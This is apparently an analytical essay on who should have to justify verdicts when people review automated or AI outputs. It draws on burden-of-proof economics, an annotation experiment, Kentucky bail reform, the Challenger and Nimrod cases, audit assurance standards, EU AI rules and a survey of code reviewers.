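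Szalay notes in a footnote that the ideal outcome becomes possible again if the principal sometimes learns the truth independently and can therefore punish an agent whose report contradicts it. This works less well in a review queue, because a reviewer who guesses "sound" is right 98% of the time, whereas an agent who guesses in a continuous range of situations will almost certainly be wrong.

Suppose an auditor rechecks every output in the worked example and fines the reviewer 100 for each wrong clearance, on top of the existing penalties. A reviewer who never looks pays an average of 2 per output in these fines, and one who inspects pays 0.4. Inspecting therefore saves 1.6 per output in fines, well short of the 3.7 needed to change the reviewer's behaviour. The auditor has to check both whether the verdict was right and whether the justification reflects an inspection.

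Many procedures also have a third verdict, such as "unable to determine" or "refer to a colleague", which really is a middle action. If a reviewer loses 1 unit by referring an output and 6.7 by inspecting it, and nobody questions referrals, the reviewer will prefer to refer, and the work just passes to someone else. Abolishing referrals would stop this, but it would also force a reviewer who has looked hard and is still unsure to pretend otherwise, which is the same kind of waste as in Szalay's middle situation. Penalising reviewers who refer an output without examining it would be less wasteful, if the organisation can detect it.

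Szalay also briefly describes a two-option case, in which a manager either tries something new or keeps the status quo. A bias towards innovation can improve results on average because it leads the manager to screen new ideas more carefully, even though the manager sometimes tries a bad one. The nearest equivalent would be a review queue that presumed outputs were faulty. With 98% of outputs sound, such a queue would do more damage than the faults unless its reviewers were very diligent.

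### Committees that bind themselves

Li's *A Theory of Conservatism* (2001) studies groups whose members are tempted to leave the fact-finding to one another. As Szalay summarises the result, a committee inclined to hire a candidate should commit itself to hiring only on strong evidence in the candidate's favour, and a committee inclined to reject should commit itself to rejecting only on strong evidence against. Requiring stronger evidence for the option the group already prefers makes further information more valuable to its members, so they gather more of it.

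In the worked example, suppose a panel is inclined to clear outputs and only one member inspects a given output. Under default approval, the inspection changes the panel's verdict only when it finds a fault, which happens for 1.6% of outputs. If the panel instead holds back every output that nobody has supported with evidence, the inspection changes the verdict on the other 98.4%, which would otherwise be held back. This gives a member who wants sound outputs released a reason to inspect them.

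But the higher bar encourages panel members to gather evidence only if they are committed to keeping the bar. Once they have the evidence, the bar can only block outputs they would like to release, so they would rather drop it. If they expect to drop it, they have no more reason to gather evidence than before.

A manager in the worked example is also tempted to waive the rule. Suppose an output lacks an adequate justification and the manager can't tell whether the reviewer checked it. If the reviewer didn't, the output is still 98% likely to be sound, and the expected harm from releasing it is 20 units. If the reviewer did check it but explained the decision badly, the chance of a fault is about 0.4% and the expected harm is about 4 units. So if holding back a sound output does more than about 20 units of harm, the manager does best to waive the rule in either case. Each waiver is sensible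 on its own, but after a few, reviewers will learn that a missing justification has no consequences.

Szalay therefore limits the theory to settings where the principal cannot easily reconsider. Courts qualify because nobody can rewrite the law for each trial, and some firms qualify because their policies are so ingrained, or their reputations so valuable, that they will not reconsider. Stephenson raises the same difficulty for legal constraints on officials, but concludes that commitment sometimes seems possible, even without an outside enforcer.

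An organisation can use software as a crude way to commit itself to requiring evidence, by blocking the release of an output while the justification box is empty. But this only commits the organisation to collecting text. Someone still has to judge whether the text contains evidence, and that person can be lenient.

Another approach is to require effort rather than results. *Evidentiary Standards and Information Acquisition in Public Law* (Stephenson, 2008) analyses what evidence a court should demand before it lets a government agency act. The court can encourage research by forbidding action without supporting evidence, though this will sometimes block good decisions. It can also do so by letting the agency act even if the evidence is unfavourable, but in a review queue that would mean releasing outputs with known faults, which is hard to recommend. Stephenson also considers a court that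 makes research the condition for acting, whatever the research finds.

The equivalent rule for reviewers would let them clear an output once they can show they examined it, even if they cannot prove it sound. This rule would be less tempting to waive, because it would not block outputs that someone has examined in good faith. The batch signing that former Cigna employees described would have failed even this modest test. The rule has an obvious weakness, since reviewers can open a file without reading it.

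### Who should bring the evidence

A two-sided rule requires evidence for either verdict, but the reviewer need not be the one who supplies it. The system that produced the output, or the people who run it, could supply some of it. Legal economists have worked out when to put a burden of proof on one party or the other, mostly by asking who can meet it at lower cost.

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, consider a plaintiff who says that something happened, such as an act of negligence, and a defendant who denies it. Both know what the evidence shows, but the court does not. Whoever carries the burden will present the evidence if it supports them, and otherwise nobody presents anything. To keep costs down, the court should put the burden on the plaintiff if

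(probability that it happened) × (plaintiff's cost of showing it) < (probability that it did not) × (defendant's cost of showing that)

Where the burden should fall therefore depends on how likely each side is to be right and how hard its evidence would be to produce. Courts usually put the burden on plaintiffs, which makes sense if most people obey the law. The exceptions tend to reflect the same two considerations. A debtor who claims to have already paid must prove it, since producing a receipt is easy. A surgeon who leaves an instrument inside a patient may have to show that they were careful, because careful surgeons rarely do that.

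If the reviewer is the plaintiff, claiming that an output is faulty, and the maker is the defendant, the formula strongly supports approval by default. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer should carry the burden of proof unless showing a fault costs more than 49 times as much as showing that an output is sound. If the costs are equal, a warning sign such as a failed test would shift the burden to the maker only if it were at least 49 times as common among faulty outputs as among sound ones.

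The argument depends on both parties already knowing what the evidence shows. A plaintiff who knows they are in the wrong stays silent and spends nothing. A reviewer starts out knowing nothing about a particular output and has to spend effort inspecting each one. In this respect, the reviewer is more like a court that investigates for itself, which Hay and Spier also discuss. Such a court has to gather evidence whether or not anything happened, which usually costs more than leaving the job to a party who already knows.

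This favours asking the maker for evidence. Inspecting an output from scratch costs the reviewer 5. If the maker could attach test results or sources for less than 4, and the reviewer could check them for 1, their combined cost would fall. Lowering the inspection cost *c* to 1 would also make inspection worthwhile for the reviewer at a 2% error rate, even without audits, provided the reviewer still catches at least 62% of the faults. That condition could fail if the maker supplies an empty justification instead of evidence, because a fluent but misleading one could lower the catch rate *q* along with *c*.

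Whether objectors should have to give evidence also depends on whether they are usually right. Hay (1997), in *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, observes that a plaintiff who expects to go to trial has no reason to bring a claim they know to be bad. If all claims were brought this way, it would be wasteful to make plaintiffs prove them, and cheaper to let defendants rebut the occasional bad one. The usual rule makes sense only because some plaintiffs are unsure of their case and others hope to extract a settlement. Likewise, if reviewers flagged only real faults, they could object with a click and give no reason. But the careful reviewer in the first section's example was wrong in more than half of their flags, and defensive flaggers are wrong more often, so it is reasonable to ask reviewers to state the fault.

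A burden of proof may also change how carefully the maker works, though theories disagree on this. In Hay and Spier's basic model it makes no difference, because the truth comes out whoever has the burden, as long as the legal standard of care is sensible. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that the burden influences someone's conduct most when it falls on the other party, which for an output would be the reviewer. However, this result concerns lawsuits, where the other party wants to win. A reviewer who gains little by proving a fault is a much weaker opponent, so the result may not carry over.

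Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, asks a related question: how strong the evidence should have to be. When a court punishes past acts, a lower standard of proof deters more harmful behaviour but also discourages harmless behaviour that might be mistaken for it. A maker who expects trouble over every unsupported output has similar reasons to be careful and to withhold sound outputs that are hard to explain.

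According to Kaplow, the standard of proof should be set differently for decisions about the future, such as licensing a driver or approving a drug. It should depend on how common harmful cases are and how much is at stake either way. Someone who wants to drive hazardous loads, for example, should have to meet a higher standard than an ordinary motorist. Most output review is also about the future, since the reviewer decides whether to let an output take effect.

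In the worked example, suppose that releasing a sound output is worth 10 units. If a fault would do 100 units of harm, releasing an output without inspection risks only 2 units on average, so requiring evidence would be a mistake. If a fault would do 1,000 units of harm, the average risk is 20, so the output should wait for an inspection, and a clean result lowers the risk to about 4. If a fault would do 10,000 units of harm, the risk is still about 41 after a clean inspection, which is too high to release the output. A second clean inspection, equally good and fully independent of the first, would lower the risk to about 8, just low enough for release.

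## Rules that demand reasons only from reviewers who object

One-sided rules like those of IPIC and GitHub are meant to ensure that whoever deals with an objection knows what it is. They also make objecting more work than agreeing.

In the inspection inequality, *pq*(*dL* − *f*) > *c*, that extra work is part of *f*, the effort of writing up and defending a flag. If *f* alone rises, the reviewer needs a higher error rate before looking is worthwhile, and a reviewer who has looked but remains unsure needs stronger suspicions before objecting. If the output has a chance *r* of being faulty, the reviewer loses *r* · *dL* on average by clearing it and *f* by flagging it, and so objects only when *r* is above *f*/*dL*.

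With the earlier values (*c* = 5, *q* = 0.8 and *dL* = 100), the two thresholds rise as follows.

| Cost of an objection (*f*) | Error rate above which inspection pays | Chance of a fault above which an unsure reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | Any |
| 20 | 7.8% | 20% |
| 40 | 10.4% | 40% |
| 60 | 15.6% | 60% |
| 80 | 31.3% | 80% |
| 95 | None | 95% |

Adding a box to a form can therefore set a standard of proof that nobody chose. At an error rate of 10%, doubling *f* from 20 to 40 stops the reviewer looking for faults, which raises the number released per 1,000 outputs from 20 to 100. At 2%, the reviewer was already not looking, so the only effect of the higher *f* is that they no longer object to faults they happen to notice.

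The last column could be good news, though. A reviewer who no longer objects on a weak suspicion will also stop fewer sound outputs.

### Annotators who had to supply the right answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and the worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they controlled the location and type of the errors.

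Half of the workers could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. The experiment also independently varied whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the basic £1.95. Since the first three tables were part of the treatment, Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure.

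Workers who had to supply the value rejected fewer figures, and made more false clearances and fewer false flags. Their raw accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other workers, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. The drops in rejections and false flags remained in a regression that adjusted for the workers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task, but the difference in accuracy did not.

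In their abstract, Beck and colleagues mention only the harm the requirement did by reducing engagement and making people more willing to accept wrong suggestions. The full results are more balanced. Raw accuracy rose by roughly one correct verdict for every seven workers, so the requirement must have prevented more false flags than it added false clearances. The regression adjusts for time spent, which might hide part of the requirement's effect if the requirement itself changed how long people took, so it is not clearly a better guide than raw accuracy. It seems safest to conclude that the extra work changed the mix of mistakes but had little effect on their total.

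That total depends on the error rate. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, far more than is normal for a working system. If the two kinds of mistake changed at the same rates in a queue with 95% sound outputs, the requirement would improve accuracy more, because there would be many more sound outputs to protect, but it would still let more faults through.

The experiment also does not show why false flags fell. The workers may have wanted to avoid typing, or they may have discovered that the AI's figure was right while looking for the correct value, in which case the requirement helped them check. Asking for a reason instead, in a box that accepts any sentence, would not help them check in this way.

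The bonus made no meaningful difference. One worker in ten received it, so it was worth 7.5 pence on average, and many may have thought it out of reach. Difficulty is another explanation. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the accounting rules. More effort would not have helped much on one table, where the figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know those rules, and only 21% gave the right verdict.

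Whether the first three figures were right or wrong also had no effect on later verdicts. Workers' prior opinions of AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a lower opinion of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

Beck and colleagues suggest that one group should judge the outputs and another should correct the ones it rejects. This would bring *f* back down for the judges, but it would also remove any benefit of making them look up the answer. The task had only ten screens, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a correction requirement affects someone who has already reviewed hundreds of tables that day.

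### When fewer objections mean fewer mistakes

The case for a one-sided rule is strongest when the system is better at the task than its reviewers. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study, for instance, would have done better to follow the stronger AI than to use their own judgement, so a rule that made them hesitate before overruling it could have helped.

The careful reviewer in the first section catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs. Suppose nobody rechecks the flags, and each false flag turns a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose also that having to give a reason deters half of the false flags and a quarter of the correct ones. These two proportions are invented, but the pattern resembles the one Beck and colleagues found.

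| Per 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty | No objections allowed | Objecting takes a click | Objecting takes a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that get through | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Sound outputs overturned | 0 | 47.5 | 23.75 |
| Total mistakes | 50 | 57.5 | 43.75 |
| Harm, if a false clearance is ten times as bad as a false flag | 500 | 147.5 | 223.75 |

Here free objection leads to more mistakes than no review at all, and requiring reasons leads to the fewest. But the ranking changes once a false clearance does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false flag. Beyond that point, the organisation would rather accept the extra false flags.

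The argument also depends on the system being more accurate than the reviewer when the two disagree, which average accuracy does not establish. A reviewer who would do worse than the system on 1,000 outputs may still be right in most of the 40 where they object, especially if they have information that the system lacks. A higher *f* removes the objections reviewers are least confident about, which is useful only if their confidence is related to whether they are right.

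### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Bail is a common example of a decision that an algorithm might make better than American judges do. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant may go home before trial and on what conditions, often a sum of money that many cannot pay. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that handing these decisions to a predictive algorithm could cut jail populations by 42% without increasing crime.

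Court officers in Kentucky already used a checklist, mostly about criminal history, to score defendants as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that low- and moderate-risk defendants be released without having to post money. The officer read out the case to the judge by phone, and the judge decided within a few minutes. A judge who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, but in practice a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

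The output here is the recommendation, so a judge clears it by releasing the defendant without money bail and flags it by demanding money or ordering detention. A false flag can keep someone in jail needlessly. The legislature put the burden of giving reasons on judges who flag, because it wanted fewer people locked up. A related provision in the Kentucky Revised Statutes (2011), which covers certain drug charges, requires the court to issue a written order with reasons when it denies release but not when it grants it.

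Judges did become more lenient. To separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Among defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the recommendation raised the rate by 7.6 points, from 16%. That estimate falls to 6.2 points after allowing for judges who may have ignored the scores before the law.

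Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. The figures differ partly because many defendants had previously paid their bail and gone home. The median judge overruled the recommendation roughly two-thirds of the time, granting release without money bail to only 37% of the defendants for whom the law recommended it.

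More than half of the initial rise in releases without money bail had disappeared by early 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson and Doleac report that the overall release rate fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they don't cover much of this reversal.

Judges could satisfy the reason requirement with the two words "flight risk", and it evidently did not deter many of them from objecting. The phrase is close to an empty justification, since a judge could say it about almost anyone. The judges also had strong reasons to object. Kentucky elects them, and Stevenson and Doleac argue that voters punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime but rarely notice when a judge jails a harmless person. In the model's terms, *f* was tiny, while *dL*, the expected penalty for clearing a bad recommendation, was large.

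Albright thinks the recommendation worked by lowering that penalty. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release. This protection makes any recommendation easier to follow, including a bad one. If it lowered *dL* from 100 to 50 in the worked example, inspection would be worthwhile only at error rates above about 21%, up from 7.8%. However, Kentucky introduced the recommendation and the duty to explain departures together, so studying the reform cannot show how much each contributed.

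Among defendants with identical scores, the recommendation also helped white defendants more than Black ones, which widened the gap between them. Albright attributes most of this to differences between judges, because those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to change their decisions. No one could have detected the problem from a single stated reason, since "flight risk" sounds equally plausible in each case. Detecting it requires comparing many decisions, including those in which the judge followed the recommendation and gave no reason.

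Smith (2026), in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, describes a similar weakness in bail hearings across many states. The law lists numerous factors for courts to weigh, but hearings run like an assembly line, and courts often set bail from a schedule of offences. Smith proposes requiring courts to put their determinations in writing. Kentucky's experience suggests that the effect would depend heavily on the details of the requirement, above all whether a stock phrase would satisfy it.

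### Objectors who cannot prove their case

Kentucky's judges could object with almost no evidence. The opposite problem arises when an objector has good reason to worry but cannot meet the standard of proof.

On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. They feared that the rubber seals in the boosters' joints would not work properly in the cold. The coldest previous launch had been at 53 degrees Fahrenheit and the forecast was far below that, so they had little data on how the seals would behave. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

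Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when a flight review normally required proof that it was safe. No automated system had recommended the launch, but the case shows how much a burden of proof can matter when data are scarce. The lack of evidence about cold seals would normally have been a reason to delay the launch, but that evening it counted against the people who wanted to delay.

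English law made a comparable switch for computer evidence. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as impractical. The courts then returned to the presumption that worked against the sub-postmasters.

On paper, the presumption gives the objector only a burden of production, but in Hay and Spier's terms it put that burden on the party for whom evidence cost the most. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption from January to April 2025. One difficulty is deciding how far to extend any change, because prosecutors also depend on text messages and breathalyser readings, and few people want an expert witness for each of those.

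### Which verdict the law makes reviewers explain

Laws on automated decisions cover whether a person must be involved in much more detail than what that person must show. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The article does not require the human to give reasons for upholding or overturning the decision. It also leaves it to the person affected to request a review, so a decision that nobody contests stands.

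*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret, disregard, override or reverse outputs. These requirements do not oblige overseers to explain why they override or accept an output. An organisation could satisfy the article with a well-designed override button and still ask anyone who uses it for a written explanation.

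The one exception to this neutrality applies when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This puts the burden on approving the match, since it can't be used if the reviewers do nothing. But the reviewers don't have to state any evidence, so both could still click to confirm without checking. National or EU law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst damage.

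Article 14 does not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, migration and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight bodies. Most high-risk systems in use before those dates will fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

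The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a paper on human oversight in 2025 and a checklist in 2026. Both are advisory, so neither creates a legal duty to explain a verdict.

The ICO advises organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. This is a sensible way to learn where a system goes wrong, but an organisation that logs reasons only for overrides has adopted a one-sided rule, and its reviewers will find it quicker to agree than to object. The ICO also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. To guard against this, an organisation also needs some record of why its reviewers agreed.

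| Rule or guidance | Reasons for accepting the output | Reasons for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not required, but two people must confirm a biometric match | Not required |
| European Data Protection Supervisor's paper and checklist | No legal duty | No legal duty |
| ICO advice on override logs | Not part of the log | Advised |
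| Kentucky's 2011 bail law | Not required | Required, but a few words suffice |
| English presumption about computers | Not required | Some evidence of a malfunction |

None of these rules requires reviewers to explain why they approved an output. The text of the European rules is neutral, so whoever designs the review form decides which reviewers must give reasons.

### Asking the agency to prove that review works

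Green's proposal would place the burden of proof on an agency, which would have to justify an algorithm and its human oversight before any reviewer sees an output. If the research showed that reviewers could not do what the agency expected of them, the agency could no longer cite their presence as a safeguard.

The evidence could vary greatly in quality. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the AI Act, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist could confirm that Cigna's medical directors had the power to reject a denial. A trial would have had to test whether they rejected any wrong denials, which seems unlikely given that they spent 1.2 seconds per case.

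Green's approach also has drawbacks. The decisions that an algorithm would replace may be bad too, and nobody demands equivalent proof for them. Kentucky's judges, for example, had never had to show that their unaided bail decisions were sound. If testing delays a system that would have done better, the old process continues to harm people in the meantime. An agency could reduce this problem by testing the existing process alongside the new one.

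It is harder to know how long a successful test remains valid. A trial in Kentucky in the second half of 2011 would have found judges responding to the recommendations but missed the decline that followed. Improvements to the system can also invalidate the result, because a reviewer who inspected every output during the test may stop looking once errors become rarer. An agency would therefore need to repeat the test after each upgrade, even one that made the system more accurate.

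## What evidence a clearance must contain, and what happens when it is missing

An organisation that makes reviewers justify their approvals has to decide what counts as a justification, which is harder than deciding what counts as an objection. A reviewer can support an objection by pointing to one fault that others can check, but no single fact shows that an output has no faults, because there may always be one that nobody thought to look for.

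For most outputs, evidence can only make a fault less likely, but there are a few exceptions. For example, a program called a proof checker can settle whether a formal proof is valid by verifying every step. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the theorem is the one people wanted.

### What makes the evidence good

Good clearance evidence would probably have come out differently if the output had been faulty. In the worked example, inspections find 80% of faults, and a clean inspection lowers the chance of a fault from 2% to about 0.4%. If inspections found only half the faults, a clean one would lower the chance to about 1%. A tick that reviewers put on every output, faulty or not, leaves it at 2%.

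The evidence should also be easier to produce by examining the output than by making it up, so that reviewers gain nothing by faking it. Evidence can meet one condition and fail the other. Copying out an output by hand is tedious to fake but shows little about whether the output is sound. The sentence "I ran the test and it passed" would be informative if true, but a reviewer can type it without running the test.

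Suppose an AI agent changes an online shop's payment code so that it resends a request if the payment company does not reply within five seconds. If the company has already taken the money and only its reply was late, the second request could charge the customer again. A reviewer could support a clearance in several ways.

| Form of evidence | What the reviewer supplies | If the code can charge twice | Effort to invent |
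|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | "I have reviewed this change and approve it" | The same signature | Seconds |
| Checklist | Ticks beside "errors handled" and "tests pass" | Probably the same ticks | Seconds |
| Named test with its result | A simulated late reply, after which the customer has paid once | The test fails | High, if software records the run |
| Independent re-derivation | A second version written from the specification, and a comparison of the two | The versions differ, unless both contain the mistake | High, if someone else can run the comparison |
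| Structured safety argument | The claim that no customer pays twice, split into smaller claims with evidence for each | At least one smaller claim should lack good evidence | Moderate, since padding is easy |

A signature has some value because it identifies who is responsible if the change goes wrong. But it doesn't prove that the signer reviewed the change, since Cigna's doctors also signed their denials. A checklist can remind reviewers of things they would otherwise forget, and it is much harder to fake if it requires specific answers. For example, a reviewer has to open the code to answer "Which line prevents a second charge?", and a colleague can quickly check the answer.

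The named test is strong evidence about late replies but almost no evidence about anything else. The reviewer can check that the test works by removing the protection against double charging and confirming that the test then fails. The test must also have run on the code that the shop is about to release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) ties each verdict to the exact version of the output, the version of the checking tool and the environment in which the tool ran. If the agent edits the payment code after the test passes, the result applies only to the earlier version.

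Re-derivation can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but it takes about as much work as writing the code again, so it suits small, critical pieces. It also fails if both authors misread the specification in the same way.

The safety argument might rest on three claims: every repeated request carries the same payment number, the payment company ignores repeats of a number it has already processed, and the number survives if the shop's server restarts between attempts. A test could support the first claim, and the payment company's documentation could support the second. If nobody has checked the third, writing out the argument exposes the gap, but this helps only if the gap can stop the release.

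### A safety case for an aircraft presumed safe

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The year before, the aircraft's original manufacturers had finished its safety case, a structured argument meant to show that it was safe to operate.

The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The extract attributes these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But an aircraft with a rare, lethal hazard could easily have the same record.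 The Nimrod had also had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had not prompted concern.

Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry, later told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that 40% of the risks in the safety case were still open or poorly controlled when officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. These included the risk that destroyed the aircraft. Staff at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

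The procedure required evidence, but nothing happened when that evidence was visibly incomplete. Audits might not have helped, because Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process rather than the substance.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in writing them. He agreed with two University of York researchers that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should show where more work is needed. Someone who starts from the conclusion "this is safe" can easily end up looking for evidence to support it. For the payment code, a reviewer would do better to list the ways a customer could pay twice and say what prevents each one. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people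 use them properly.

### Two levels of assurance

Auditors can approve something without claiming more than they know. In a full audit they give *reasonable assurance*, which means they do enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low and then state a positive opinion, such as that a company's accounts are fairly presented. When they give *limited assurance*, they do less work and report only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a significant problem.

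Auditors do much less work for limited assurance than for reasonable assurance. They mostly question managers and look for figures that seem out of line. Under a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of American public companies, a review of interim accounts does not include inspecting the underlying records, testing the company's internal controls or corroborating what managers say.

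| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's work | Questions to managers and comparisons of figures | Also tests of records and controls, and outside evidence |
| Auditor's conclusion | Nothing has come to our attention | The accounts are fairly presented |
| Work on the payment code | Read the change, ask how it handles late replies, and run the existing tests | Also simulate late replies and restarts, and confirm how the payment company treats repeats |
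| Reviewer's conclusion | I made these checks and found no fault | The code will not charge a customer twice, for these reasons |

Limited assurance suits a reviewer who has searched and found no fault but cannot show that the output is sound. However, a reviewer who never looked could also truthfully say that "nothing has come to my attention". The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *10010 Limited Assurance Engagements* (2020) addresses this by requiring the auditor to summarise the work done and state that it provides substantially less assurance than a full audit would.

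An auditor who finds signs of a significant problem must also keep investigating until they can conclude either that the problem is significant or that it is unlikely to be. They cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because they lack enough evidence for a positive opinion. Review queues need the same restriction, or a reviewer who cannot show that the payment code is safe could clear it by choosing weaker wording.

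An organisation should therefore choose the level before the review starts, according to how much harm a fault could do. It can also raise the level over time. The IAASB, which sets international auditing standards, reports in its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that most jurisdictions requiring assurance of companies' sustainability reports are starting with limited assurance and plan to move to reasonable assurance.

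### What code reviewers accept as enough

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about how they review code changes. Each person answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI, including what most often convinces them that they have verified a change well enough to approve it.

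| Main ground for approval | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer's own reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation from the author, or from the person who prompted the AI | 15.9% | 8.8% |

Respondents most often cited tests as their ground for approving human-written changes and their own reasoning for approving AI-written ones. The drop in reliance on explanations could be due to chance. About half gave the same ground for both.

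The share of respondents who said they run or inspect tests to check complicated logic was higher for AI-written changes, at 65.0% against 52.1%. They used tests to investigate these changes but were less willing to treat a pass as sufficient. Rahman and colleagues point out that an AI-written test can pass while repeating a mistaken assumption in the code. For example, if an agent's code doesn't account for late replies from the payment company, the agent is unlikely to write a test for them.

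A reviewer's own reasoning may lead to better decisions, but it is poor evidence for anyone else because colleagues cannot rerun it as they could a test. "I reasoned through the critical cases" is no justification unless the reviewer names the cases and explains what the code does in each.

These answers are also self-reports, so people may misremember what they do or describe what they think a careful reviewer should do. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, although they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Rahman and colleagues also cite studies reporting that many changes submitted by AI agents receive no human review. The survey is therefore better evidence of the standard reviewers endorse than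 of the one they apply.

### When no verdict arrives

The survey also asked what reviewers do when part of a change is probably fine but they cannot verify it in time.

| Usual response | Human-written changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
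| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

Reviewers choose for themselves here, but an organisation can decide in advance with a *lapse rule*, which determines whether an output passes or waits if nobody gives an adequate verdict by the deadline.

Suppose 1,000 outputs arrive each week and the reviewers have time to inspect only 800. As before, 2% are faulty, inspections find 80% of the faults, and reviewers never flag a sound output.

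| | Output passes | Output waits |
|---|---|---|
| Faults released per week | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Sound outputs released per week | 980 | 784 |
| Backlog after ten weeks | 0 | 2,000 |

Releasing the 200 uninspected outputs avoids a backlog, but they account for more than half of the released faults. Holding them for inspection lets fewer faults through, but after ten weeks a new output waits two and a half weeks, and the delay keeps growing.

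Letting outputs pass at the deadline is default approval with a delay, and it also undermines the two-sided rule. A reviewer who lets the deadline go by does not have to write a justification, so nobody can catch them writing an empty one. Even if reviewers remain liable for missed faults, doing nothing carries an expected loss of 2 units, compared with 6.7 for inspecting. Lapses are easy to count, so the organisation could charge reviewers for each one, and a charge above 4.7 units would make inspecting better for them than doing nothing. Reviewers could still avoid the charge by writing an empty justification, so somebody would have to check the justifications as well.

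If outputs wait until a reviewer acts, they are no longer cleared by default, but reviewers come under pressure to shorten the queue. They can do so equally well by inspecting an output or by clearing it with an empty justification. A backlog also makes reviewers' time more valuable, which raises the cost of an inspection, *c*. If *c* rises from 5 to 8, auditors have to catch 6.7% of empty justifications, up from 3.7%, to keep reviewers inspecting outputs.

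A waiting rule also needs a mechanism that can hold the output back. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the software. If the shop's release system can publish the payment code without a verdict, the code will pass when the review lapses, regardless of the written policy.

Neither lapse rule gives the reviewers time to inspect the other 200 outputs. The organisation has to hire more reviewers, accept fewer outputs, or decide which ones need a justified clearance.

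### When the requirement is worth its cost

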